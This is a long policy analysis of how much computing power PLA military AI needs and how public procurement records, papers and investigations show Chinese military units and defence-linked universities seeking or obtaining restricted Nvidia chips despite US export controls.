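Real military use offers a check on these numbers. During a 38-day air war against Iran in 2026, the US military relied on the Maven Smart System, a set of planning and targeting tools made by Palantir. Breaking Defense reports that use peaked at about 20 billion tokens in a day. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, counts more than 50,000 users, which works out to about 400,000 tokens per user on the peak day. Under the base case's assumptions, about 110 H100s could have handled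 that day's use.

That number is surprisingly small, given that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, also called compute "a bottleneck" in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. Maven may use models with far more than 70 billion active parameters. Token counts may also leave out much of the processing of drone video and satellite images. Demand also jumped to a peak about 45 times the earlier one, so a system sized for peacetime would have failed its users when they most needed it.

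A military can also run short of compute on one network while chips sit idle on another, because secret networks are separate from public ones and from each other. According to a 2025 opinion article in Stars and Stripes, access to GPUs varied widely across the Pentagon and nobody had a full picture of who needed what. The PLA could have the same problem however many chips it has.

The hundredfold increase from agents is still a guess. Stanley put agent use of the system at 894 million tokens a day, which about five H100s could handle under the base case's assumptions. But demand can grow fast. The Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, reached 1.7 million active users in about six months, and those users had built 100,000 agents, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026).

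A headquarters without enough chips would have to ration computing power. It could limit agents to a few senior staff, accept slower answers, or switch everyone to a smaller model. Ordinary processors can take over some of the simpler work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, notes that the South Korean cloud company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Intel Xeon CPUs for some AI applications.

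### Simulation and learning by trial and error

A drone's software can learn to fly through a forest by reinforcement learning in a simulator. At each step, the simulator computes what the drone's sensors would detect, the model selects an action, and the simulator computes the result. A scoring rule rewards progress and penalises crashes, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to favour actions that scored well. One training run may take billions of steps.

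The compute needed for training depends mostly on the model's input. A small control model with 10 million parameters might receive only speeds, positions and distances. If it acts once and learns once in each of 10 billion steps, training takes 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or less than two hours on an A100 at 40 per cent use. If the model has to interpret a camera image at every step, at 100 billion operations per image, the total rises to 4 × 10²¹. That would take one A100 about a year, or 100 of them just under four days. The simulator needs additional compute. Ordinary processors can calculate a drone's motion, but rendering billions of realistic images needs GPUs.

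Simulating commanders with language models takes even more compute. A war game might have 20 model-driven players who each take 50 turns and use 10,000 tokens per turn. Playing it 10,000 times on a 70-billion-parameter model would take 1.4 × 10²² operations, or five to six days on 100 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation. With ten chips it would take nearly two months, so planners might settle for 1,000 games.

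Fewer simulated test runs mean weaker evidence that a system is safe to use. If a system completes 30,000 independent simulated missions without a dangerous failure, its developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in the simulator is below one in 10,000. After 3,000 such missions, the developer can be equally confident only that the rate is below one in 1,000. A military short of compute might therefore field its drones on time but know less about when they fail, or delay them until it has done the testing.

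Flight tests, recorded flights by human pilots and simpler simulators can all replace some of this computing. Real tests use up aircraft and time, but they catch errors that a simulator introduces. The American military is trying to combine real tests and simulation. Stanley describes Ender's Foundry, a simulation environment for developing tactics and teamwork between people and machines. It draws on data from live exercises.

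There is little public evidence of how much compute the PLA needs at this step. McFaul and Bresnick cite one request for a server with H20 chips to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", and another for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, about what 1,100 processor cores deliver in a year. Neither request is large compared with the compute used to train a leading language model.

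### On-board computing

If the ship detector runs on a drone at 30 frames a second, it needs 3 trillion operations a second. Nvidia sells a small module, the Jetson Orin Nano Super, that draws up to 25 watts and has a peak speed of 17 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 33 trillion 8-bit operations. The detector would use less than a fifth of the module's 16-bit peak.

Six cameras would need 18 trillion operations a second, which is more than the module can do with 16-bit numbers and over half its peak with 8-bit numbers. The designer could then examine ten frames a second instead of 30, or use a smaller detector. A language model is limited by the module's memory, which is only 8 gigabytes. A model with 8 billion parameters fits if each parameter takes half a byte, but the module's memory speed would limit it to about 25 tokens a second. At the same half byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter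 model needs 35 gigabytes and doesn't fit.

The drone's weight, battery and cooling set these limits, so a national shortage of data-centre chips has little effect on them. The module's total processing performance, as American rules measure it, is about 270. That is below the 2022 threshold of 4,800, so the rules' performance limits do not cover the module, although bans on sales to military users still can.

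Chinese analysts have long argued that weapons need only older chips. Beijing researcher Zhou Chenming said in 2023, in the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately*, that the PLA's active weapons ran mainly on 45- and 28-nanometre chips, which Chinese factories can make. A year earlier, the newspaper compared the main processor of the American F-35 fighter to a consumer chip from about 2004. Military designers value stability and resistance to interference above speed, and weapons take so long to develop that their chips are old by the time they enter service.

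This argument is weaker for AI than for weapons in general. Unlike a flight computer, a drone's AI processor may have to recognise ships in video, and one that can do so on a few watts must be made in a fairly modern factory. In China, such processors may compete with data-centre chips for scarce production lines, so a shortage of factory capacity could affect drones even though each one needs only a small chip.

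### Which steps are exposed to chip limits?

There are few public estimates of how much compute military AI needs, and most come from American officials. Stanley's statement describes a plan for three sizes of computing centre. National centres of 100 megawatts or more would train the largest models, regional centres of 10 megawatts or more would adapt them to local data, and mobile units of up to 1 megawatt would analyse sensor data near the fighting. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, a national centre could power at least 50,000 chips, a regional centre at least 5,000 and a mobile unit at most about 670.

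Fifty thousand H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in two days, so the Pentagon evidently has much larger models in mind, or many at once. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports a request of $29.5 billion for the programme in fiscal 2027. The plan shows what officials seeking money for a rich military would like, and a poorer military could do useful work with less.

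Training a leading general model is clearly vulnerable to chip limits, since no ordinary substitute closes a millionfold gap in compute. Training a narrow detector and running it on board are barely vulnerable. Adaptation and simulation fall in between, and become more vulnerable when the model is large, the simulator has to produce images, or a war makes the work urgent. Lennart Heim, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that tighter controls would affect military work that is "computing intensive", such as training or deploying frontier models.

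The PLA can avoid training, the step most exposed to a shortage, by using a model that a civilian company has trained, but it still needs chips for inference. One headquarters would be easy to equip even in a shortage. The 550 H100s it would need have a combined processing performance of about 8.7 million, below the 12 million at which the new American rule on rented computing begins to apply. A hundred such headquarters would need about 55,000 H100s, more than 1 per cent of the chips that CSIS forecast for all of China, or about 7,000 if they used a model that needs as little compute as V4.1-Flash.

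## What can public sources show about the PLA's use of AI?

Nobody outside the PLA can say how many of its headquarters run a large language model, or how well the software works. Most of the public evidence comes from documents that Chinese military units, universities and companies published for purposes such as finding suppliers, protecting inventions or winning orders. American officials know more but publish only some of it. Press coverage can confuse seeking a technology with having it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* described the PLA as "actively purchasing" the chips, but the evidence consisted of about 500 records of units trying to get them.

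### Seven steps from ambition to routine use

A scale of seven steps helps to keep such claims apart. The table follows an imaginary program that recognises ships in satellite images.

| Step | What happens | Public sources that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated ambition | A general calls for AI that finds ships | Speeches, doctrine, military newspapers |
| 2. Research paper or patent | A military university describes a method | Journals, patent offices |
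| 3. Procurement notice | A naval unit asks for the software | Procurement sites |
| 4. Contract award | The unit names a supplier | Procurement sites, company announcements |
| 5. Delivery | The unit receives and installs the software | Official assessments, occasionally company records |
| 6. Trial or exercise | A crew uses it in a drill | State media, foreign forces, official assessments |
| 7. Routine use | Crews rely on it from day to day | Official assessments, occasionally foreign forces |

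A project can fail at any stage between research and use. The method may not work outside the laboratory, the tender may attract no acceptable bid, the supplier may deliver something other than what was ordered, and the crew may switch off software it does not trust. Even routine use does not prove that a system works well.

A unit that downloads an open-weight model and installs it on computers it already owns has no reason to publish a procurement notice, so it may be using AI without leaving any purchase record.

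A source low on the scale can be better evidence about chips than one higher up. If a military university's researchers write that they trained a model on Nvidia's A100s, they probably had access to A100s, whereas a procurement notice for A100s shows only that somebody wanted them.

### What procurement records leave out

The PLA publishes notices partly to attract bids from companies that have never worked for it and need to know what to offer. The public record therefore leans towards commercial products and small experiments, and it omits secret projects. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system among their documents, and the PLA's most important wartime command software could also be absent.

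CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) analysed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, drawn from more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. AI and autonomy accounted for about 1.9 per cent of the public contracts that the PLA awarded from April to November 2020. The researchers thought that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The PLA's main interests seemed to be intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles.

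CSET published the raw contract data, so other researchers can check the work. But the study is a poor guide to what the PLA buys today, because it covers purchases made before the broad American chip controls of 2022 and before large language models became widely useful.

*China's Military AI Wish List*, the 2026 study by Probasco and colleagues, has a much larger sample, but it consists of requests, which are one step further from actual use. The documents are mostly purchase announcements, advance disclosures of planned purchases, requests for quotations and open tenders from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used a list of keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to find the AI-related ones. The model also translated the documents and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese.

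The published analysis defines "AI-related" broadly. It includes data collection, virtual-reality platforms and smart manufacturing, so the total of more than 9,000 requests covers much more than AI weapons. It also leaves most of the requests about robotics, autonomous vehicles, semiconductors and satellites for later studies, so it is much more useful on command and target recognition than on drones or chips.

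Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task or technique because some notices were too vague and others covered several tasks. In requests about space, "algorithm" might mean AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object a sensor should detect. The researchers included these doubtful cases. They had no information on how well any resulting product performed or whether the PLA adopted it. They suspect that the small budgets reflect low expectations for each project.

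The notices are no longer online, and the researchers did not cite individual notices because of their sensitivity, though they invite questions from readers. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check a quotation or find out whether a request led to a contract. The older, smaller study is stronger in this respect.

Some investigators record how far each purchase got. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, labels entries "not yet awarded" or "contract awarded". One of its entries shows how loosely analysts can connect a buyer with the military. Shanghai Maritime University sought Nvidia chips for a stated civilian purpose, the remote control of a container terminal. C4ADS points out that the university has supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state defence manufacturer, which is a reason to look further.

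A contract award does not guarantee delivery. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found that private companies had won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer company in northern China, had one of the biggest. In February 2026, a notice on the PLA's procurement platform barred the company from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding materials. The ban is a good reason not to accept suppliers' claims without checking them, though it does not prove that the company's earlier products were bad or missing.

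Searching procurement records for "Nvidia" can miss some purchases of its chips and wrongly suggest others. According to WireScreen, a business-intelligence firm, American AI chips were frequently disguised in these records inside server systems described as Chinese. A buyer may also name a well-known Nvidia chip only to indicate the performance it wants, then accept a different one.

### Papers, patents and the Reuters review

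In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. The reporters found references to DeepSeek in a dozen tenders that PLA bodies had issued that year, and to Alibaba's Qwen in only one. They also found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that could recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. The article does not explain how the reporters selected the documents, so they give examples of the PLA's AI work, but the counts cannot be used to estimate shares of all of it.

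Reuters said it could not establish whether all the products existed, whether the PLA had bought the scouting robot dogs requested in one tender, or whether military researchers had obtained their Nvidia chips before or after the American restrictions. It also could not verify all the tenders that the Jamestown Foundation had examined.

Patents are weak evidence of a working system. An inventor can patent an idea without building a product, and Chinese universities have long rewarded staff for filing. China normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, or earlier if the applicant asks, and it handles secret defence inventions through a separate system. So public patents tend to show older work and leave out the most sensitive work.

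Patent applications can reveal what equipment researchers had. Reuters counted 35 applications mentioning Nvidia's A100 chips, filed over two years by academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and at seven civilian universities with a history of defence research. Only 15 applications from these institutions mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. These counts don't establish which chips the military now prefers, because an A100 bought legally in 2021 can appear in a patent filed in 2025, and new Ascends may be running in places that file no patents.

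Researchers have reasons to exaggerate their results. For example, a group at Xi'an Technological University reported that its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a team of human planners. Reuters could not verify the claim, and even if the timing is right, it does not show that the assessments were good.

Criticism from inside the Chinese system deserves more weight because the critics have less to gain from it. The Jamestown Foundation cites evaluations in which defence research institutes complained of unstable response times, tests too small to support firm statistical conclusions, and results that others could not reliably reproduce on a strained network. Some models also produced overly aggressive target assignments. These complaints suggest that Chinese researchers have run at least some tests of DeepSeek for military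 tasks, and that the tests did not settle whether it is suitable for them.

A newer Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained Chinese models on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Papers that describe experiments their authors carried out are good evidence of what happens in the laboratory, but they do not show that any of the resulting models reached a combat unit.

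### Parades, state media and foreign observers

Parades and exercises can show that a machine exists and that troops have handled it. For example, Chinese state media have released images of armed robot dogs in military drills. But a video of a robot crossing a field does not show whether software or a soldier with a remote control is steering it. State media also choose what to film, and parades are partly meant to impress foreign militaries.

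Company brochures are similarly weak evidence of what the PLA uses. When the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle in February 2025, Communist Party officials promoted it as a sign of military progress. The unveiling is evidence that Norinco has a product, or at most a working prototype, but not that the PLA has bought it. The Department of War examined similar claims made at China's Zhuhai Airshow in 2024 and judged the advertised AI features to be either "aspirational" promises or "modest" abilities for narrow tasks.

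Public statements occasionally establish that a model is in use. An engineer who had worked on the PLA's J-15 and J-35 fighters told a Chinese news service in 2025 that their team was using DeepSeek. This is evidence that the model is used in aircraft design, but not that it is used in cockpits or command posts.

Foreign forces that encounter the PLA are another source. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a CSIS study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on accounts from naval, air force and army operators in the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere. Most did not want to be named. These operators can describe how PLA crews behave outside staged Chinese footage. They know much less about the PLA's software, since a pilot who watches a drone hold its position cannot tell whether an AI model or a distant operator is flying it.

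### What American officials say, and how firmly

American agencies can use satellites, intercepted communications and human sources, so their assessments could in principle reach every step of the scale. The public versions usually leave out the evidence, so readers have to rely on the wording.

The Department of War's 2025 report states that, as of 2024, China's defence industry was "researching, developing, and delivering AI capabilities to the PLA". The claim of delivery is unhedged, but the report does not name a system or give a quantity. The department also says that the PLA "continued experimenting" with AI, and that AI and unmanned systems appear increasingly in PLA exercises. Because the latter statement groups AI with unmanned systems, it may mostly describe drones.

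The report's most concrete statement about use is that Chinese state-affiliated cyber actors had used AI to scout networks, manipulate people into giving up information and refine their commands. "State-affiliated" may include groups outside the PLA. The department can be more specific about hardware, which observers can see, unlike a program on a headquarters server. It describes a large drone, the WZ-9, flying intermittently from an airbase in the South China Sea in December 2024, and infers that the aircraft is "semi-operational".

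The department states as fact that DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. It also states that Huawei had stored about a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory and used shell companies to obtain about two million Ascend processor dies from TSMC. It does not attribute any of these stocks to the PLA.

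A policy brief by FDD (2025) says the report notes that the Chinese military "remains reliant on American AI chips", but the report's passages on chips support a weaker conclusion. They say that a lack of high-performance chips constrained China's AI sector, and that Chinese companies and institutes, many with military or state ties, still acquired American components. The report's strongest statement about the PLA is a prediction that better chips will "almost certainly" underpin the PLA's plans for AI. American intelligence agencies use that phrase for odds of at least 95 per cent. Here it expresses confidence that the PLA needs advanced chips, not necessarily American ones.

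The report is also dated. The department issued it on 23 December 2025, but The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) notes that it covers events only through the start of 2025. It therefore misses most of the PLA's interest in DeepSeek, whose reasoning model R1 appeared that January. No 2026 edition had been published by early December 2026. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) uses information up to 14 March 2026, but covers threats worldwide and has only about a page on AI.

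American sources draw partly on Chinese ones, so the two are not fully independent. The Pentagon's previous report, which DefenseScoop quotes, relied on PLA publications to explain the PLA's interest in deepfakes and cited complaints by Chinese military researchers about a shortage of staff with language skills. Probasco and colleagues cite Pentagon reports on PLA doctrine. If these sources agree that the PLA wants a technology, they may be repeating the same Chinese articles.

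Congressional reports can draw on both public and classified material. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China received classified briefings for their joint report of November 2026, which has a classified annex. The report mainly covers American companies that use Chinese models. According to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), its public part cites PLA notices requesting DeepSeek and other Chinese models but identifies no live operation in which the military used DeepSeek.

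The committees had "moderate confidence" that visits to the AI company Zhipu by people associated with a military cyber unit indicated a channel between the company and the unit. In intelligence reports, that phrase usually means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for a firmer judgement. The annex may contain better evidence, but a reader without a security clearance cannot give it any weight.

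### What one notice proves

In a May 2025 notice, for example, the PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s said it wanted to use two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, for research on electromagnetic and infrared characterization, according to McFaul and Bresnick. This probably means modelling how objects appear to radar and heat sensors, which could help recognise targets, design decoys or hide aircraft.

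If the notice is genuine, it shows that a military laboratory wanted a specific American chip more than two and a half years after Washington restricted its sale to China. It also shows that the laboratory planned to use Chinese civilian models for military research.

The notice supports some inferences but doesn't prove them. The staff probably thought that a supplier could find H100s, because buyers rarely ask for a product they have no hope of getting. They probably also meant to adapt the models, because just running them would take far fewer than 16 chips. "DeepSeek-70B" probably refers to a version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own larger model.

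Stronger evidence would look different at each step:

- For a contract award, a published result would name the winning supplier and a price. A price far below the usual cost of 16 H100s would point to other chips.
- For delivery, investigators would need an acceptance record, shipping papers or serial numbers that Nvidia could match to a sale.
- For a trial, the laboratory might publish results obtained on the chips. Evidence of a military trial would have to show troops testing a system that came out of the research.
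- For routine use, signs would include maintenance contracts, operator manuals, training courses and repeated reports from units.

None of this would show how much the export controls mattered, which depends on what the laboratory did if the H100s never arrived. If it finished the same work a month later on Huawei's chips, the controls delayed the work by a month. They had a larger effect if the laboratory dropped the project or settled for a much smaller model.

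McFaul and Bresnick state in a heading that the PLA "is acquiring" advanced American chips, but they acknowledge that their documents do not let them assess the scale of its use. The request for the H100s supports this caveat better than it supports the heading.

### Why counting notices can mislead

The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports 540 requests for specific chip models from 2019 to 2025. That count is weak evidence of how many chips the PLA owns, because one notice can ask for two chips or two thousand. If 100 notices in one year each requested four chips, and 40 notices the next year each requested 50, the number of notices would fall by 60 per cent while the number of chips requested rose from 400 to 2,000.

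One planned purchase can also produce several notices. A unit may announce that it plans to buy a server, publish the tender and then cancel it. Under China's tendering law, a tender with fewer than three bidders fails and the buyer has to invite bids again. A shortage of chips could increase the number of notices, because units whose suppliers cannot deliver have to issue new tenders.

Secrecy can make the PLA's use of AI appear to shrink when it is growing. If a successful experiment becomes a classified programme, its notices disappear from public sites just as the PLA starts to rely on it. Notices may also become rarer when a unit has bought enough servers and can install new models on them for free.

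The notices also reflect which models are in fashion. The Jamestown Foundation told Reuters that notices related to DeepSeek had accelerated throughout 2025. Some increase was almost inevitable because the model had only just become famous, and part of it may have come from units that would otherwise have requested another model. The PLA had already requested Zhipu's language models in October 2024.

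Comparing studies is even riskier. CSET found 343 AI contracts for 2020, and Probasco and colleagues found more than 9,000 AI-related requests over two years, roughly ten times as many per month. But there are fewer contracts than requests, and the two studies searched in different ways. The size of the whole record is also uncertain. The Jamestown Foundation says the PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, three days of notices would outnumber CSET's entire sample for 2020.

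A count of notices could show a trend in what units openly request if researchers searched the same sites with the same terms every year, removed duplicates and recorded the number of chips requested in each notice. To estimate use, researchers would still have to follow a sample of those requests through to delivery and find out what the units did with the equipment.

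## Is the PLA still obtaining American AI chips?

Chinese universities that do military research are still obtaining American AI chips, usually a handful at a time. The evidence that the PLA's own units are obtaining them is weaker. Those units kept asking for restricted Nvidia chips by name through 2025, and suppliers won some of the orders, but the purchase records don't show whether the chips were delivered.

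### What the PLA bought in 2020

In 2020 a PLA unit could buy an American AI chip from a local dealer, probably without anyone needing an export licence. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 policy brief from CSET, examined about 66,000 purchase records from that year. It found 24 contracts in which PLA units and state-owned defence companies ordered AI chips, and identified 97 individual chips. Four American firms designed nearly all of them: Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi. The count includes chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. Engineers also use these for jobs such as processing radar signals, so not all of the 97 are comparable to Nvidia's A100.

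The researchers looked for orders of high-end chips from Huawei, Sugon and other Chinese designers and found none. Secret contracts may have included some, but almost all the chips in the public record for 2020 were American.

The PLA had bought American AI chips through seven intermediaries, none of them on an American blacklist. CSET thought that blacklisting such firms would achieve little, because others could take their place. It warned that a complete embargo could backfire and recommended controlling chips by their technical features instead of by who buys them. The October 2022 export rules took roughly this approach, so later purchase records help show whether it worked.

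### Requests since the controls

The largest study of those later records is *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026) by John Costello, a former White House cyber official who works for WireScreen. Costello examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which name a specific chip model. WireScreen's announcement of the study, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), gives counts for four Nvidia chips. The A100 and A800 together account for nearly half of the records that name a model.

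| Chip | Records naming it | When American rules let ordinary Chinese buyers have it |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Late 2022 to autumn 2023 |
| H800 | 17 | Early 2023 to autumn 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Not since late 2022, about when Nvidia began shipping it |

The 58 H100 records are the strongest evidence of evasion, because hardly any H100s can have reached China legally. The 177 A100 records are harder to interpret, because some are older than the ban and a supplier could have filled some later orders with A100s imported before it. The A800 records date from the year or so when Nvidia could sell the chip to China, so they may involve no evasion unless the buyer was on the Entity List.

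Units could make these requests openly because American export law binds the seller. As Tom's Hardware points out, Chinese law did not forbid buying or using the chips.

The buyers came from nearly every branch of the PLA, and the largest was the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), the buyers included units that simulate nuclear explosions and plan war games. In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s and required them to run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by guessing. Chips like the A100 suit this work because they can test many guesses at once, but neither password cracking nor a conventional simulation of a nuclear explosion involves an AI model. Counting every request for an "AI chip" as military AI therefore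 exaggerates the PLA's AI work.

The controls made it harder for the PLA to buy American AI chips. Some tenders from the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes, failed after the 2022 and 2023 rules, and the institute had to relist them in another form. Costello told The New York Times that the military took about a year to adapt. It lowered some technical requirements and brought in new kinds of suppliers to hide its role. WireScreen traced 374 companies behind the transactions, from large listed distributors to shell companies with one employee, and describes firms that switched from trading food to selling GPUs in a single day.

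In an April 2026 article, McFaul and Bresnick reported finding hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware in PLA procurement documents from the previous three years. The PLA most often tried to buy the chips directly, as in a request for sixteen H100s. It requested both restricted and unrestricted chips. Two of the article's other examples look less like evasion on closer inspection.

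In July 2025 the PLA requested a high-performance server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest this could help model weapons, among many other things. Chinese companies had bought large numbers of H20s legally before the ban that April, so a local dealer could have supplied the server from stock.

In July 2024, a PLA unit requested 10 million core-hours on a physical supercomputing cluster and required that the supplier "be able to provide NVIDIA V100 or A100 GPU compute resources". A core-hour is an hour's work by one core of an ordinary processor, so the figure doesn't show how much GPU time the unit wanted. A supplier could have met the requirement with V100s alone, or with A100s that arrived before the ban. The V100 dates from 2017 and does 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance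 of 2,000, too low for the American performance limits to cover it. The notice is good evidence that the unit's software ran on Nvidia chips, but not that anyone smuggled them.

Renting AI chips is harder to police than buying them, however the chips were obtained. The chips stay in a commercial data centre and the military sends only its computing jobs, so American officials have no shipment to stop. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force, for example, awarded Paratera, a listed Chinese computing company, a 20-million-yuan ($2.8 million) agreement for GPU time. At an assumed price of 10 yuan per chip-hour, that would pay for about 230 chips running for a year.

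### How far the orders got

The New York Times reports that the WireScreen records show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips on the military's terms, but don't show that the chips were delivered. Costello nevertheless told the newspaper that the data prove "directly and irrefutably" that American technology equips the Chinese military. The records don't prove this for the A100s and H100s, although it would be surprising if none of the agreed orders had arrived.

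The best-documented cases reached quite different stages. The Wire China describes two awards from 2022, while a Reuters review that appeared in NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* (2025) describes a request from August 2025.

| Date | Military buyer | Order | Step shown | Could the chips have entered China legally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Cyberspace Force unit, Guangdong | Accelerators for 780,000 yuan | Award | Unclear, as the model is not public |
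| Late 2022 | Signals-intelligence unit, Nanjing | Four Nvidia workstations, as part of a building contract | Award | Probably |
| January 2024 | Cyberspace Force unit, Beijing | Four servers with A100s | Request | Yes, before autumn 2022 |
| July 2024 | PLA unit | Supercomputer time with V100s or A100s | Request | Yes |
| July 2025 | PLA buyer | Server with H20s | Request | Yes |
| August 2025 | Air Force Medical University, Xi'an | Eight H200s | Request | No |

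Sitonholy, then a top-tier Nvidia partner, won the Guangdong contract. No record shows whether it delivered, but in 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned the company for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernization. American officials apparently had evidence that Sitonholy had obtained something for the military, though not necessarily under this contract.

In the biggest award in the WireScreen study, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List since 2015, ordered a cluster of 474 servers from the distributor Digital China for 396 million yuan (about $55 million). WireScreen's announcement does not name the chips. Each server cost about $116,000, at most a third of the price of the smuggled servers that Nanos and colleagues traced through South-East Asia. The cluster might contain older Nvidia chips, Chinese chips or mostly ordinary processors.

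A supplier's links to Nvidia are weak evidence of what it delivered. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's more than 120 Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted institutions, defence contractors or buyers whose names are concealed in the records. The records do not show that each deal included Nvidia products. Some Nvidia products are also legal to sell to blacklisted universities, if they are made outside the United States and are not too powerful.

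### Universities that work for the military

There is stronger evidence of completed purchases by civilian universities with defence ties. The best known are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of engineering universities that are all on the Entity List. In 2019, 13 to 26 per cent of employed graduates from six of them worked for defence contractors, according to The Wire China. A chip in one of their laboratories may therefore be used for a missile project, a medical study or a student's thesis.

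Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military*, published in June 2026, found at least seven universities with military ties seeking H200s. Two of them, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, belong to the Seven Sons, and both wanted to rent the chips. Records going back to 2011 showed more than 25 universities and laboratories using or seeking older Nvidia chips. Several blacklisted institutions said on their own websites that they already had these older chips, which is better evidence of possession than a tender, though they may have bought them legally years ago. Bloomberg found no violation of export controls and could not tell whether any of the seven universities had obtained H200s.

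In November, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that Northwestern Polytechnical had bought H200s the month before. According to Seeking Alpha's *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips* (2026), the university bought two chips on 21 October from a local supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). It had also signed five contracts in 2026 to rent H200s and other advanced Nvidia chips from Chinese companies.

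These two chips may have entered China legally, since ByteDance and Tencent had begun receiving licensed H200s by then. If so, somebody resold them to a buyer that the United States has blacklisted since 2001. Otherwise, somebody smuggled them in. Either explanation would show a weakness in the controls, but each would need a different remedy.

Other investigations found similar purchases:

- C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a fact sheet of July 2026, counts at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese universities and research institutions procured between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. One award was for four A100s for a research institute under the industry ministry.
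- Reuters' *Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers* (2026) describes purchases of American-made servers with restricted chips. There were four buyers, two of them known for PLA research, according to 3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. One was the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites.
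- WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) examined 54 records from seven months at Tsinghua University, a leading civilian university with some defence ties, and found that it was still acquiring A100s and H100s.
- Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported in November on another blacklisted institution.

Little of the buying in C4ADS's sample is plainly military. None of the buyers in its published examples is a PLA unit, and their stated purposes include a hospital's AI platform and a smart classroom. In a follow-up that September, C4ADS (2026) judged that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly and its government records cover about six months. That seems right, but we can't infer from it what share of the uncounted chips went to defence work.

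### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia answers these reports by arguing that the PLA has reason to avoid American chips and does not need them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of security concerns. A spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". He also said that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far above the quantities in the records.

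The argument that the PLA would avoid American chips for security reasons is reasonable for weapons, since no military would want a missile to depend on a chip whose maker answers to the enemy's government. Public procurement notices cannot test this because they leave out major weapons. But they show cyber and signals-intelligence units, which should be especially wary of foreign hardware, ordering Nvidia equipment. Parts of the PLA have therefore accepted the risk, at least for laboratory and data-centre work.

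A unit adapting an existing model needs very few chips, so 100,000 is the wrong benchmark. That many might serve a company training or running a leading general model. Michael Deng, an analyst quoted by Bloomberg, thinks a single server with eight H200s is enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for cyber operations or autonomous weapons development, and would do the work much faster than Chinese chips. Nvidia has also dismissed the chips at issue as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". The January 2024 request alone would come to 32 chips if each of the four servers held the usual eight.

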